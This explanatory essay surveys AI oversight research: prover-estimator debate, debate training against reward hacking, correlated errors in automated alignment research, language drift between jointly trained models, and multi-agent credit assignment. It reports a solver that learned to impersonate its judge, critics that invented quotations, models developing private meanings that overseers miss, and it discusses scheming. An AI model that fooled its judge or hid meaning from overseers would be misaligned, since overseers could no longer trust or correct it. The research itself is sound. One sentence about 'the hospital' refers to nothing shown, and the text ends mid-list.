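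The opponent is also learning, but practice may not help. For example, a quick test shows that the product of two huge primes has factors, so a debater who denies this is clearly wrong. But if the debater divides the possible factors into 100 intervals and claims that each one contains no factor, the opponent has to locate a factor to refute a particular claim. The security of RSA encryption depends on that being infeasible.

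### Prover-estimator debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which loses much of the benefit of following a single path.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the single path but no longer ask the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, divides the claim. The other, the *estimator*, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then chooses which subclaim to examine, and earns a reward if it can show that the estimator's probability was wrong in a direction it named beforehand. The debate runs as follows:

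1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no at random with that probability, and the prover gets a small reward if the result matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim, p, is too low, too high or about right. It also divides the claim into q subclaims.
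3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. There are 2^q combinations, so it can express a belief that certain subclaims would be false together.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random, using the estimator's probabilities, and works out whether the current claim would be true in that case (v = 1) or false (v = 0).
5. The prover receives w × s × (v − p), where s is +1 if it said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of the round. The estimator loses the same amount.
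6. The prover picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the estimator's probability for it becomes the new p. After d rounds of division, a person judges the last subclaim, and that verdict supplies v.

For example, if the estimator gave a claim a probability of 30%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%, a prover that said "too low" gains 0.5 times the round's weight on average. The weights increase each round, so that an estimator that lies early and tells the truth later loses more from the inconsistency than it gained from the lie.

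Now take the 100-step argument again. The estimator can say that the conclusion is certainly false and that each step has a 99% chance of being true, with exactly one false step somewhere. These estimates are consistent with one another. If the prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The argument that would win 99 out of 100 ordinary debates gets no reward here, even though the estimator still cannot locate the flaw.

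An honest prover also needs protection, because an estimator could cast a little doubt on every step of a sound argument. For this Brown-Cohen and colleagues require *stability*. A division is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the answer to the whole claim is wrong with probability at most ρε:

P(subclaim i is wrong) ≤ ε for every i ⇒ P(claim is wrong) ≤ ρε

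One example is the claim that most published studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim is wrong at most 4% of the time. An argument with 100 steps that must all be true has ρ = 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, one step is always wrong, and so is the conclusion. The condition has to hold however the errors coincide, so it does not assume that they are independent.

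In an earlier version of the paper, the definition of stability used conditional probabilities, and the main theorem contained an error. The paper's last three authors found and fixed the error, and a July 2026 revision uses the definition above.

The theorem has two parts. First, if the division is stable and the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up, an honest prover expects a total reward of at least

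1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever the estimator does. Second, for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

P(the prover's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small allowance for error. Being right more often therefore pays. If the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator adapts to it, then at equilibrium the prover answers almost all questions correctly. Stability also affects how quickly the debaters could learn this. In ordinary debate with ten subclaims per round and three rounds, an opponent choosing at random finds a single hidden flaw about once in 1,000 debates. In the new protocol, the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows with ρ^d, which is 64 if ρ is 4.

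If the division is not stable, only the second part of the theorem holds. A dishonest prover still can't expect to profit, but an honest one may lose its reward. Suppose that 100 steps are all true and all necessary, and the designers set ρ to 4. In a debate with one round of division, the prover would earn 1/4² = 0.0625 with an honest estimator, but only 0.01 with an estimator that pretends one unknown step is false, so the estimator does better by lying. Setting ρ to 100 removes this incentive but lowers the honest prover's guaranteed reward to 1/100² = 0.0001, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a noisy training run.

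The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, including many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit proofs to a computer proof checker and use the protocol for claims that depend on a lot of imprecise evidence.

Two features of the proof make me-too implementations harder than the theorem suggests.

The computation needed for the estimator's strategy grows roughly as q × 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This is 128 for two subclaims but more than ten billion for ten, so a long argument has to be spread over many rounds with few subclaims each. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could tell them from the truth, which nobody can do in practice because it requires knowing the truth. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find it some other way.

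### What trained debaters have learned

Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both roles in *When Debate Fails*. They used small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on questions about long reading passages, with larger models in place of the human judge. They trained the estimator on the accuracy of its probabilities and the prover on the rewards from the debates.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities were close to 50% at every level, although it could see the passage. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or near zero, and its behaviour hardly changed during training. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work at equilibrium may not be learnable by ordinary training, and that the failure is structural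 rather than a matter of scale. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second is hard to establish with models this small, which could barely divide a claim.

Google DeepMind had more success with a simpler form of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgements supply the reward.) The model wrote a solution as the solver, then attacked it as the critic. A weaker frozen model voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results.

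When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near the peak. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. In preliminary experiments, frozen critics did no better than no critic, which suggests that oversight worked here because the critic kept adapting.

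Without a word limit, the critic learned to write long critiques that won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit them to 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

In a post about the same experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because users will only ever see the solver's first answer, and the critic's job is to challenge that answer as strongly as possible. But they admit that the word limit may also prevent the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate on code, logic and mathematics, and found that it worked better than a single advocate only when the judge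 was above a certain level of ability.

None of this shows a trained debater producing obfuscated divisions. Guan and Hou used shallow trees and did not measure obfuscation, and the solver in the DeepMind experiments never had to divide its claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) nevertheless treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to give the right result. For trained models this is still a prediction, but a plausible one, because people found the strategy without much difficulty and both the solver and the critic learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

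### Passing judgements up to the whole

Even if debate settled every subclaim correctly, someone would still have to combine the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which considers plans to have AI agents research whether the next generation of AI is safe. The research would produce an overall probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this probability could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming either. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote this paper, the original debate proposal and the paper on prover-estimator debate.

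One difficulty is that some subtasks still require judgement, such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new one. Experts could disagree about this, but most oversight protocols assume that a person can give a clear and correct verdict on each subtask. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing the task helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

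The other difficulty is that errors in the parts may not be independent. Suppose that ten papers each conclude that the new model is safe, but all rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 20% chance of being false. The chance that all ten are misleading is then 20%, rather than the roughly one in ten million that independent errors would give. Even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is correct, a combined assessment that treats the errors as independent will be far too confident. Shared errors are more likely when agents have the same weights and training, or when reviewers have the same biases.

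Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols do not handle this well because debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument whose parts are simple to recombine. This criticism fits the 2018 proposal better than prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator can report that ten subclaims would probably fail together. But the estimator must first identify the assumption they share, and a person who judges one subclaim at the end cannot see whether the other nine depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing how well agents predict sets of correlated events, and having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check.

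The overlaps can also change when the model changes. Several papers might safely assume that the current model cannot manipulate its own training. If the next version learns to do so, all of those papers become unreliable at once, and a method of combining them that worked for the previous version will overstate how safe the new version is.

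## Two translation models trained together

Factored cognition and debate both depend on messages that people can read and take at face value. Joint training can change what those messages mean. Researchers use the term *language drift* for cases where models start out using ordinary language but gradually use it differently because their training rewards something else.

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured language drift with two translation models. The first translates French into English, and the second translates that English into German. The English is the interface between the models, and a person who reads it could check each translation separately. But the reward depends only on the quality of the German.

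### The translation game

Lee and colleagues first trained the models separately on translated TED talks, so both started with ordinary English. They then trained the models together using only the French and German captions of about 30,000 photographs. The photographs also had English captions, which the researchers used to measure what happened to the intermediate language.

Each round of joint training has four steps:

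1. The first model reads a French caption and writes an English message.
2. The second model reads the message and gives a probability to each word of the correct German caption.
3. The second model's weights change so as to raise those probabilities.
4. The first model receives the logarithm of the caption's overall probability as its reward, and reinforcement learning makes messages that earned more than expected more likely.

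If B is the second model, the reward is

R = log p_B(German caption | English message)

The table gives the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words and phrases of a translation match a reference translation. Scores for joint training are averages of three runs.

| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second model trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
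| Both trained, no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both trained, images | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both trained, language model of general text | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both trained, language model of general text and images | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| Both trained, language model of captions | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Both trained, language model of captions and images | 26.2 | 27.9 |

Without constraints, joint training raised the German score by 8.2 points and lowered the English score by 14.8. Training only the second model, with the first frozen, raised the German score by 6.1 points, presumably in large part because the second model learned to translate captions instead of talks. Training the first model as well added only 2.1 points and cut the English score by more than half.

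The experiment has scores from before and after training and a comparison with a frozen model, which is the evidence the hospital needed to blame training for its faulty drug reports. The interface was readable at first and became much less so because the models adapted.

### Why the English gets worse

One French caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. After unconstrained training, the English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The second model's German translation was nearly right. It described an older man in a black shirt looking at the table, even though the English had "teaching" where "man" should have been.

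Nothing in the reward prevents this. Suppose the first model put every English word through a secret code c, and the second model undid the code before translating. Call this new second model B′. Then

p_B′(German | c(English)) = p_B(German | English)

The reward is the same whether the models use English or the code, so training does not favor English. Both models start with English, which gives it an initial advantage, but training does not return them to it once they stop using it.

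A word can then gain a new meaning by chance. In one run of the experiment, "punk" came to mean "child", though the models had never seen it used that way. The first model used it in 15 of the 35 captions whose English version contains "child", and the second could translate it as *Kind*, the German for child. This probably happened because the first model tried "punk" at random a few times, the second learned from the correct German captions to translate it as *Kind*, and the first then started to get a good reward for using it.

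The first model also largely stopped producing small words such as "to", because the second model can often do without them. When the reference English contained "to", the unconstrained model used it only 22% of the time. It also used common words less often, possibly because they are less helpful for identifying the caption. Its messages grew so long and repetitive that Lee and colleagues had to cap them at the length of the French.

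Only half of information independence held. All the information still passed through the English, but the messages no longer meant what a reader would take them to mean. Behavioural independence failed because each model changed how it worked in response to the other.

An overseer who compares the English with the French would notice that something is wrong, but might reject good German as a result. Someone who reads only the English would picture a punk instead of a child. If a supplier replaced the second model with another English–German translator, the punk would probably appear in the German too, even though the first model had not changed since its last test.

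### What limited the drift

Lee and colleagues tried adding two terms to the first model's reward. One is the probability that a separate language model gives to the English message, which penalises unlikely English. The other ties the message to the photograph through a model trained to match captions and images, which makes it costly to write about the wrong thing. The first translator still never sees the photograph. With both terms the reward is

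R = log p_B(German | English) + β₁ log p_LM(English) + β₂ log p_G(image | English)

where β₁ and β₂ set how much each constraint counts.

Images alone recovered only 1.8 of the 14.8 points that the English had lost. A language model trained on Wikipedia articles recovered 9.3 points, and adding images recovered another 2.0. A language model trained on captions did better even without images, and with images the English ended less than one point below where it started.

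The choice of text for the language model therefore mattered more than the images. Some of that advantage may be stylistic, because BLEU scores are higher for English that resembles the reference captions. Adding images to a language model probably produced a real but small improvement. It raised the English score by one to two points in all four versions Lee and colleagues tried, about as much as the score varied between runs. They found the difference statistically significant, but their test compared sentences from one run of each method, so it doesn't rule out a lucky run.

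More surprisingly, the constraints also raised the German score from 24.5 to about 28, so better translation did not require drift. A model that can send any string of words has a vast number of possible codes to search, and keeping it close to English probably made that search easier.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeated the game with a different training rule, one that passes the second model's error signal back through the message into the first. The pattern was the same, so the drift occurs under more than one learning algorithm. The German score rose by 11.3 points and the English score fell by 10.2, or by 6.0 with a cap on message length.

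Their remedy starts by copying the first model. The copy trains jointly with a partner for a while, then translates a batch of French sentences. The original learns to imitate these translations for a limited number of steps, enough to pick up the regular patterns but not the odd ones. The second model adjusts to the updated original, and the cycle repeats. This raised the German score by 12.6 points and left the English score unchanged, without using images or a separate language model.

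The repair worked only while it continued. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued ordinary joint training, the English score dropped sharply while the German kept improving. So a pair of models whose English has stayed readable through months of careful training could still drift in the next round if someone leaves out the repair.

A simpler remedy is to keep training on the original human translations alongside the game. Lu and colleagues found that this also stopped the drift, but when they gave the human translations enough weight to keep the English at its best, the German ended 3.6 points lower than with their own method.

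### Fluent English with a different meaning

A language-model penalty is the easiest of these safeguards to apply, because it needs only ordinary text. But it scores the English without reference to the French. Lee and colleagues point out that two models could therefore satisfy it while using "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion.

Milder versions appeared in the results. The French caption for one photograph was about an American football player. With only the language-model penalty, the English was "a player of white and red talking to a coach", which is almost normal English but doesn't name the sport. The German still mentioned a footballer. Overall, the language model gave slightly higher probability to messages from models trained with only this penalty than to those from models also trained with images, but they were worse translations of the French.

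Research on *emergent communication* helps explain why this can happen. It studies artificial agents that develop a way of communicating by interacting, without a programmer defining it. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications and traces much of the field to a signalling game described by the philosopher David Lewis, in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several.

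In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) gave agents different information, a shared reward and a channel with no agreed code. A code is hard to learn by trial and error, because a useful message brings no reward until the receiver knows how to act on it. One of their methods therefore passed the receiver's error signal back to the sender during training, much as in the second version of the translation game. The agents learned to solve the test problems, and training adjusted each message to suit the particular receiver.

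*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) describes a game in which a sender and a receiver saw the same two photographs. The sender knew which one was the target and could send a single symbol. After 50,000 games, every sender-receiver pair succeeded at least 99% of the time, but this success revealed little about what the symbols meant. When Lazaridou and colleagues grouped objects by the symbol the sender used for them, the groups only partly matched human categories such as mammals and weapons. Depending on the design, between 19% and 46% of objects belonged to the most common category in their group. Some senders used only two symbols, roughly for living and non-living things.

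Those agents started without any language, so nobody would expect them to end up with English. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, instead started with a speaker trained on human captions of cartoon scenes. They also tested it with human listeners and distinguished three ways its language could drift.

*Structural drift* is a loss of grammar or fluency, such as the repeated "table". In *semantic drift*, the words no longer literally fit what they describe, as when "punk" means a child. In *pragmatic drift*, a person and the trained listener interpret the same message differently, which can happen even if the message is fluent and true.

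To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was good English and correct. They then trained more and more parts of the speaker and listener together:

| Parts trained on the shared reward | Trained listener correct | Human listener correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
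| Choice of caption, speaker's vision | 92% | 90% |
| Choice of caption, both agents' vision | 96% | 88% |

In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess which was meant, but the trained listener picked the right one. Perhaps the two models had come to use the phrase for a yellow hat, or for a picture with darker pixels. The message would pass both a grammar check and a fact check.

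People still understood most of the captions, so the damage was small. But the trained pair's own score kept rising as human understanding fell, so anyone who watched only that score would have missed the decline. In the extreme case, where the speaker had never learned English, the trained listener was right 98% of the time and people were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

Freezing the listener, so that it could not develop private conventions with the speaker, did not reliably make the speaker easier for people to understand. Of four speakers that Lazaridou and colleagues retrained this way, two improved (by 5 and 6 percentage points) and two hardly changed or got slightly worse (up 1 and down 3). Freezing the part of the speaker that writes captions and training the speaker only to choose among 20 candidates helped more. People understood the best speaker of this type 86%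 of the time, compared with 78% for ordinary captions and 62% for a speaker whose caption-writing had changed freely.

These results suggest a way to test whether the messages have changed meaning. The overseer can give the same messages to the trained receiver and to an outsider, such as a person or a copy of the receiver from before joint training, and compare how well they do. If the trained receiver improves while the outsider gets worse, the messages probably mean something new. But the gap is only a hint, because the receiver may simply have become better at the task.

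### Testing whether a message matters

A readable message can also be misleading if the receiver ignores it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish *positive signalling*, in which messages relate to what the sender sees or does, from *positive listening*, in which messages change what the receiver does. Most of the measures they reviewed detect only positive signalling.

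Lowe and colleagues trained two agents on a simple game in which each sends a message and then chooses an action, with new random payoffs every round. The messages predicted the sender's next action much better than chance, so they looked like announcements. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The original messages, which the other agent never received, predicted the sender's actions about as well (0.198 on their measure, compared with 0.202).

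The agents had not been communicating. Their actions and messages were related because the same layers of the network produced both. With separate networks for actions and messages, the figure fell to 0.028 in the smallest version of the game.

A better test changes the message and nothing else. If o is everything else the receiver observes, and m and m′ are two possible messages, the question is whether

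π(action | o, m) ≠ π(action | o, m′)

where π gives the probability of each action. Lowe and colleagues found that changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of games with two actions per player and in 99.9% of games with eight. They advise against simply switching off the channel, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful.

The same approach could show why the German caption mentions a footballer. One would change the English words one at a time and translate each version. If the footballer disappears when "coach" becomes "teacher", the second model inferred the sport from the word "coach". If no change removes him, the model may be guessing that players in photographs are usually footballers. Either explanation would be less worrying than a private code between the two models.

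This test shows that a message matters, but not that it means what people think. Showing that also requires the receiver's reaction to match the message's ordinary meaning. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a check on agents that had learned a human-defined language while hunting prey together. The experimenters placed the agents in an empty setting and inserted messages such as "prey north". The agents generally became more likely to move in the direction announced. The effect was less clear for "west" because they already tended to move west without a message. In this case, joint training had left the basic meaning of the words intact.

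### Drift in newer language models

The translation models had a single layer of 256 units, tiny by current standards, so their results may not carry over to large language models. But *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) still describes meanings as likely to drift when speaker and listener models train together, and it pairs a learning speaker with a listener that is already fluent.

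Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study a related problem in single models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is in effect a message from the model to itself, so every update changes both its writer and its reader. If training rewards only the final answer, the reasoning is as unconstrained as the English in the translation game. Sullivan and Koller prove that such training sets no upper limit on drift, whereas training a model to imitate fixed examples does set one.

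They then used both methods to train three small models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on school mathematics problems. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they showed part of it to other language models, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer the trained model would give. Reward training made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma harder to follow than imitation did, but it made practically no difference for Qwen.

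Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had answered. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour rather than when training brings out what it can already do. The results fit this conclusion, but three models and one set of problems are weak evidence for a general rule.

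Copies of Llama or Gemma trained separately on the same rewards had more trouble following one another's reasoning than copies trained by imitation. So an overseer can't count on a separately trained copy of a model to interpret that model's reasoning.

Another of their theorems states that any limit on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach. This may not hold for safeguards that limit drift only in the reasoning, because their definition of drift also covers the answer, so a model that merely becomes surer of its answers counts as drifting. In experiments, the effect of readability constraints on performance seems to depend on the task and the constraint. Constraints on the English improved the German in the translation game, but Sullivan and Koller cite a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that became easier to read but less accurate when its training penalised mixing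 languages.

The meaning of messages can change without training. In September 2026, Dineen, Ren and colleagues reported in *Despite Instructions* that some pairs of models with fixed weights came to share meanings that someone reading a single message would miss.

Models with fixed weights can also invent words, especially when their descriptions must be very short. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had four models describe pictures to one another in ordinary language. When a description could be only one word long, GPT-4o made up as many as 64% of its words, such as "Surfdog". When it could use two words, it almost always chose existing ones, and Qwen didn't invent any words even at the one-word limit. But when the instructions asked for a new and more concise language, GPT-4o invented words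 at every length limit, and a receiver that didn't know about the new language picked the right picture less often.

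## Reinforcement learners whose partners are also learning

The two translation models changed each other through messages. Learners can also affect each other's learning without messages, because the result of one learner's action often depends on what the others do at the same time. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning* is the study of such groups. In the cooperative version, each agent sees some or all of the situation and chooses its own action, and all the agents receive the same reward.

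An overseer who checks a team of learning agents one at a time must be able to judge whether a single agent's action was good. In some tasks the answer is the same whatever the partners do, but in others it changes whenever a partner learns.

### What one agent experiences

Suppose two robots have to carry a table, which moves only if both of them lift. If the second robot lifts 90% of the time, the first robot's lifts move the table 90% of the time. If training then changes the second robot so that it lifts only 30% of the time, the first robot's lifts work only 30% of the time, even though the first robot and the table haven't changed.

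In general, let s be the current state, uᵢ the action of agent i, and u₋ᵢ the actions of all the others. The environment has a fixed probability P of moving to each possible next state s′. But agent i experiences an average over its partners' policies, where πⱼ gives the probability of each action by agent j:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, uᵢ) = Σ over u₋ᵢ of [ P(s′ | s, uᵢ, u₋ᵢ) × ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ πⱼ(uⱼ | s) ]

When a partner learns, its π changes, and Pᵢ generally changes too. Many learning methods assume that Pᵢ stays fixed, so that past experience remains a good guide. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this assumption can fail even if the environment never changes. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes how one agent's update changes its partner's best response, so the partner has to adapt in turn. Researchers call this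 the *moving target problem*.

An agent's test results can therefore go out of date even if the agent doesn't change, and the cause may be hard to find. According to *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025), it is difficult to tell whether a change in reward comes from an agent's own actions or from its partners' new policies, and the work of measuring each agent's effect on the others rises steeply with team size.

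### Splitting the team's value

One simple approach is to let each agent learn alone and treat its partners as part of the environment, but this isn't guaranteed to settle on a solution. The opposite approach is to learn a value Q for every combination of the agents' actions, where Q is the total reward the team can expect after taking those actions. But eight agents with six actions each have 6⁸ = 1,679,616 combinations.

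*Value decomposition* is a compromise in which, during training, a central learner with access to all the agents splits the team's value into a part for each one. After training, each agent acts on its own part. The eight agents then need only 48 values in each situation. This is a form of credit assignment, since it turns one shared reward into a separate training signal for each agent.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced the simplest version, VDN, which adds the parts together:

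Q_total(u₁, …, uₙ) = Q₁(u₁) + … + Qₙ(uₙ)

Training adjusts all the parts to reduce the difference between this sum and the reward the team received plus the value it can expect from then on. In the original experiments, VDN did much better than agents that were each trained separately on the team's reward, and better than a single learner that controlled all the agents.

*QMIX* (2018) replaced the sum with a mixing function f that can depend on the state:

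Q_total = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The condition is that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value, Q_total. QMIX enforces this with a neural network whose weights cannot be negative. In both methods, if every agent picks its own highest-value action, the combination also has the highest Q_total.

VDN assumes that the advantage of one action over another is the same whatever the partners do. QMIX lets the advantage vary in size or fall to zero, but not change sign. Suppose the table moves only if both agents lift, moving it earns a reward of 1, and lifting carries no penalty. Lifting is then worth 1 more than resting if the partner lifts, and the same as resting if the partner doesn't. QMIX can represent these values exactly. VDN can only approximate them, although its best approximation still gives lifting a higher value than resting.

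If QMIX's assumption is true of the task, a judgement that one of an agent's actions is at least as good as another holds for every possible partner, including one that is still learning. This is so even though Pᵢ still changes. A learning partner can therefore make this kind of judgement wrong only in a task where the ranking of an agent's actions depends on what its partner does.

Even then, an overseer can't use the separate values VDN learns for each agent to measure how much that agent contributes. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that these values do not estimate an expected reward. Training could add 10 to all of one agent's values and subtract 10 from all of another's without changing the sum. The values can still rank an agent's actions.

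### A game in which the ranking reverses

*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives a small game that violates both assumptions. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If the partner plays A with probability p, the agent can expect

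- from A: 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12
- from B or C: −12p

These are equal when 32p = 12, or p = 0.375. A is the best action when p is above that value and the worst when p is below it.

| Probability that the partner plays A | Expected payoff from A | Expected payoff from B or C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −10.0 | −1.2 |
| 0.33 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| 0.50 | −2.0 | −6.0 |
| 0.90 | 6.0 | −10.8 |

Suppose an overseer tests an agent that always plays A with a partner that plays A 90% of the time, and approves it. Someone then replaces the partner with one that plays A 30% of the time. The approved agent now loses an average of 6 points per round, while playing B would lose 3.6. The agent behaves as it did in the test, but the approval was valid only for partners that play A more than 37.5% of the time.

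Learning pushes the agents further to whichever side of the threshold they start on. Two agents that begin by choosing at random each play A a third of the time, which is just below the threshold. Each finds A slightly worse and plays it less, which makes A much worse for the other, and they end up with 0 instead of 8. Random exploration doesn't get them out, because a partner that prefers B but sometimes picks at random among the three actions plays A at most a third of the time, which is still below the threshold.

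*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar tipping point in coordination games more generally. Each learning step by one agent makes its behaviour look noisier to its partner. Under standard learning, cooperation collapses irreversibly once this noise passes a threshold, even if cooperating would be much better for both agents.

### What the methods learn in the game

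Son and colleagues trained VDN, QMIX and their own method, QTRAN, for 20,000 steps. The agents always acted at random during training, so every combination of actions came up about equally often and any failure would be due to limits on what the method could represent.

| | Estimated payoff if both play A (true value 8) | Actions chosen after training | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | −5.42 | C and B | 0 |
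| QMIX | −8.08 | B and C | 0 |
| QTRAN | 8.00 | A and A | 8 |

VDN can only rank actions by their average reward, and with a random partner A averages −5.3 while B and C average −4. QMIX correctly learned that combinations without A have a reward of about 0. But it can't represent an action that is best for one choice by the partner and worst for another, so it estimated the value of all five combinations that include A at roughly their average, (8 − 4 × 12)/5 = −8.

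This decomposition was wrong from the start for VDN and QMIX, whereas the judgement about the approved agent was correct until its partner was replaced.

Son and colleagues also generated 310 games with random payoffs, again with three actions per agent. QTRAN found the best pair of actions in all of them, while VDN and QMIX both missed it in 177, so the earlier game isn't a rare exception.

### Richer factorisations and what they cost

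QTRAN learns the value of each combination in a separate network, Q_joint, and then looks for individual values that lead to the same choice. In the matrix game, where both agents see everything, the individual values have to satisfy two conditions:

- Q₁(u₁) + Q₂(u₂) = Q_joint(u₁, u₂) when both agents play their individually best actions
- Q₁(u₁) + Q₂(u₂) ≥ Q_joint(u₁, u₂) for every other pair

No other pair of actions can then beat the individually best actions, because the other pair's true value is at most the sum of its individual values, and that sum is at most the sum for the individually best actions.

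QTRAN learned values of 3.84 and 4.16 for A, which add up to the correct payoff of 8. But when one agent picks A and the other picks B, the learned values add up to 6.13, while the true payoff is −12. Someone reading the individual values would think that a partner's switch from A to B lowers the payoff by about 2 points, when it actually lowers it by 20. The method makes the right choice, but its individual values are a very poor guide to how bad a mistake would be.

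QTRAN has also been hard to scale. Son and colleagues tested it on a hunting game in which the team gains a point if at least two predators catch the prey together but is penalized if one catches it alone. With four predators and the higher penalties, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. At the highest penalty, the basic version of QTRAN never earned a positive reward either, and only a variant with stricter conditions kept improving. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says more recent methods often outperform both versions.

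Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, suggest a simpler fix: removing QMIX's restriction on the mixing function and having the agents mostly play whichever action currently looks best, instead of acting at random. In a version of the matrix game where the agents receive a reward of 12 if both play A, their method found the best pair of actions, whereas ordinary QMIX estimated that pair's value at −12.

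The higher payoff makes the game easier because it lowers the threshold from 0.375 to exactly one third, the rate at which a random partner plays A. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because their method also solved a second game in which a safe action is worth 10 whatever the partner does. The action needed for the best outcome in that game averages only 7.3 with a random partner.

Hu and colleagues also argue mathematically that, when agents mostly play what looks best, training cannot settle on individual values that lead to the wrong joint action. The argument covers only games with a single state. In the main text, it also assumes that some agent can raise the payoff by switching alone. That isn't true here, because if both agents play B, one that switches to A lowers the payoff from 0 to −12. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem for games of this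 kind.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined three other extensions of QMIX. They found that one of them can settle on a poor joint action, another sometimes can't settle on the best one, and the last may find the best one and then lose it. Their own method has the agents choose in several rounds. Take a version of the game where both playing B pays 3 and both playing C pays 5:

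1. In the first round, the agents settle on C and C, which pays 5.
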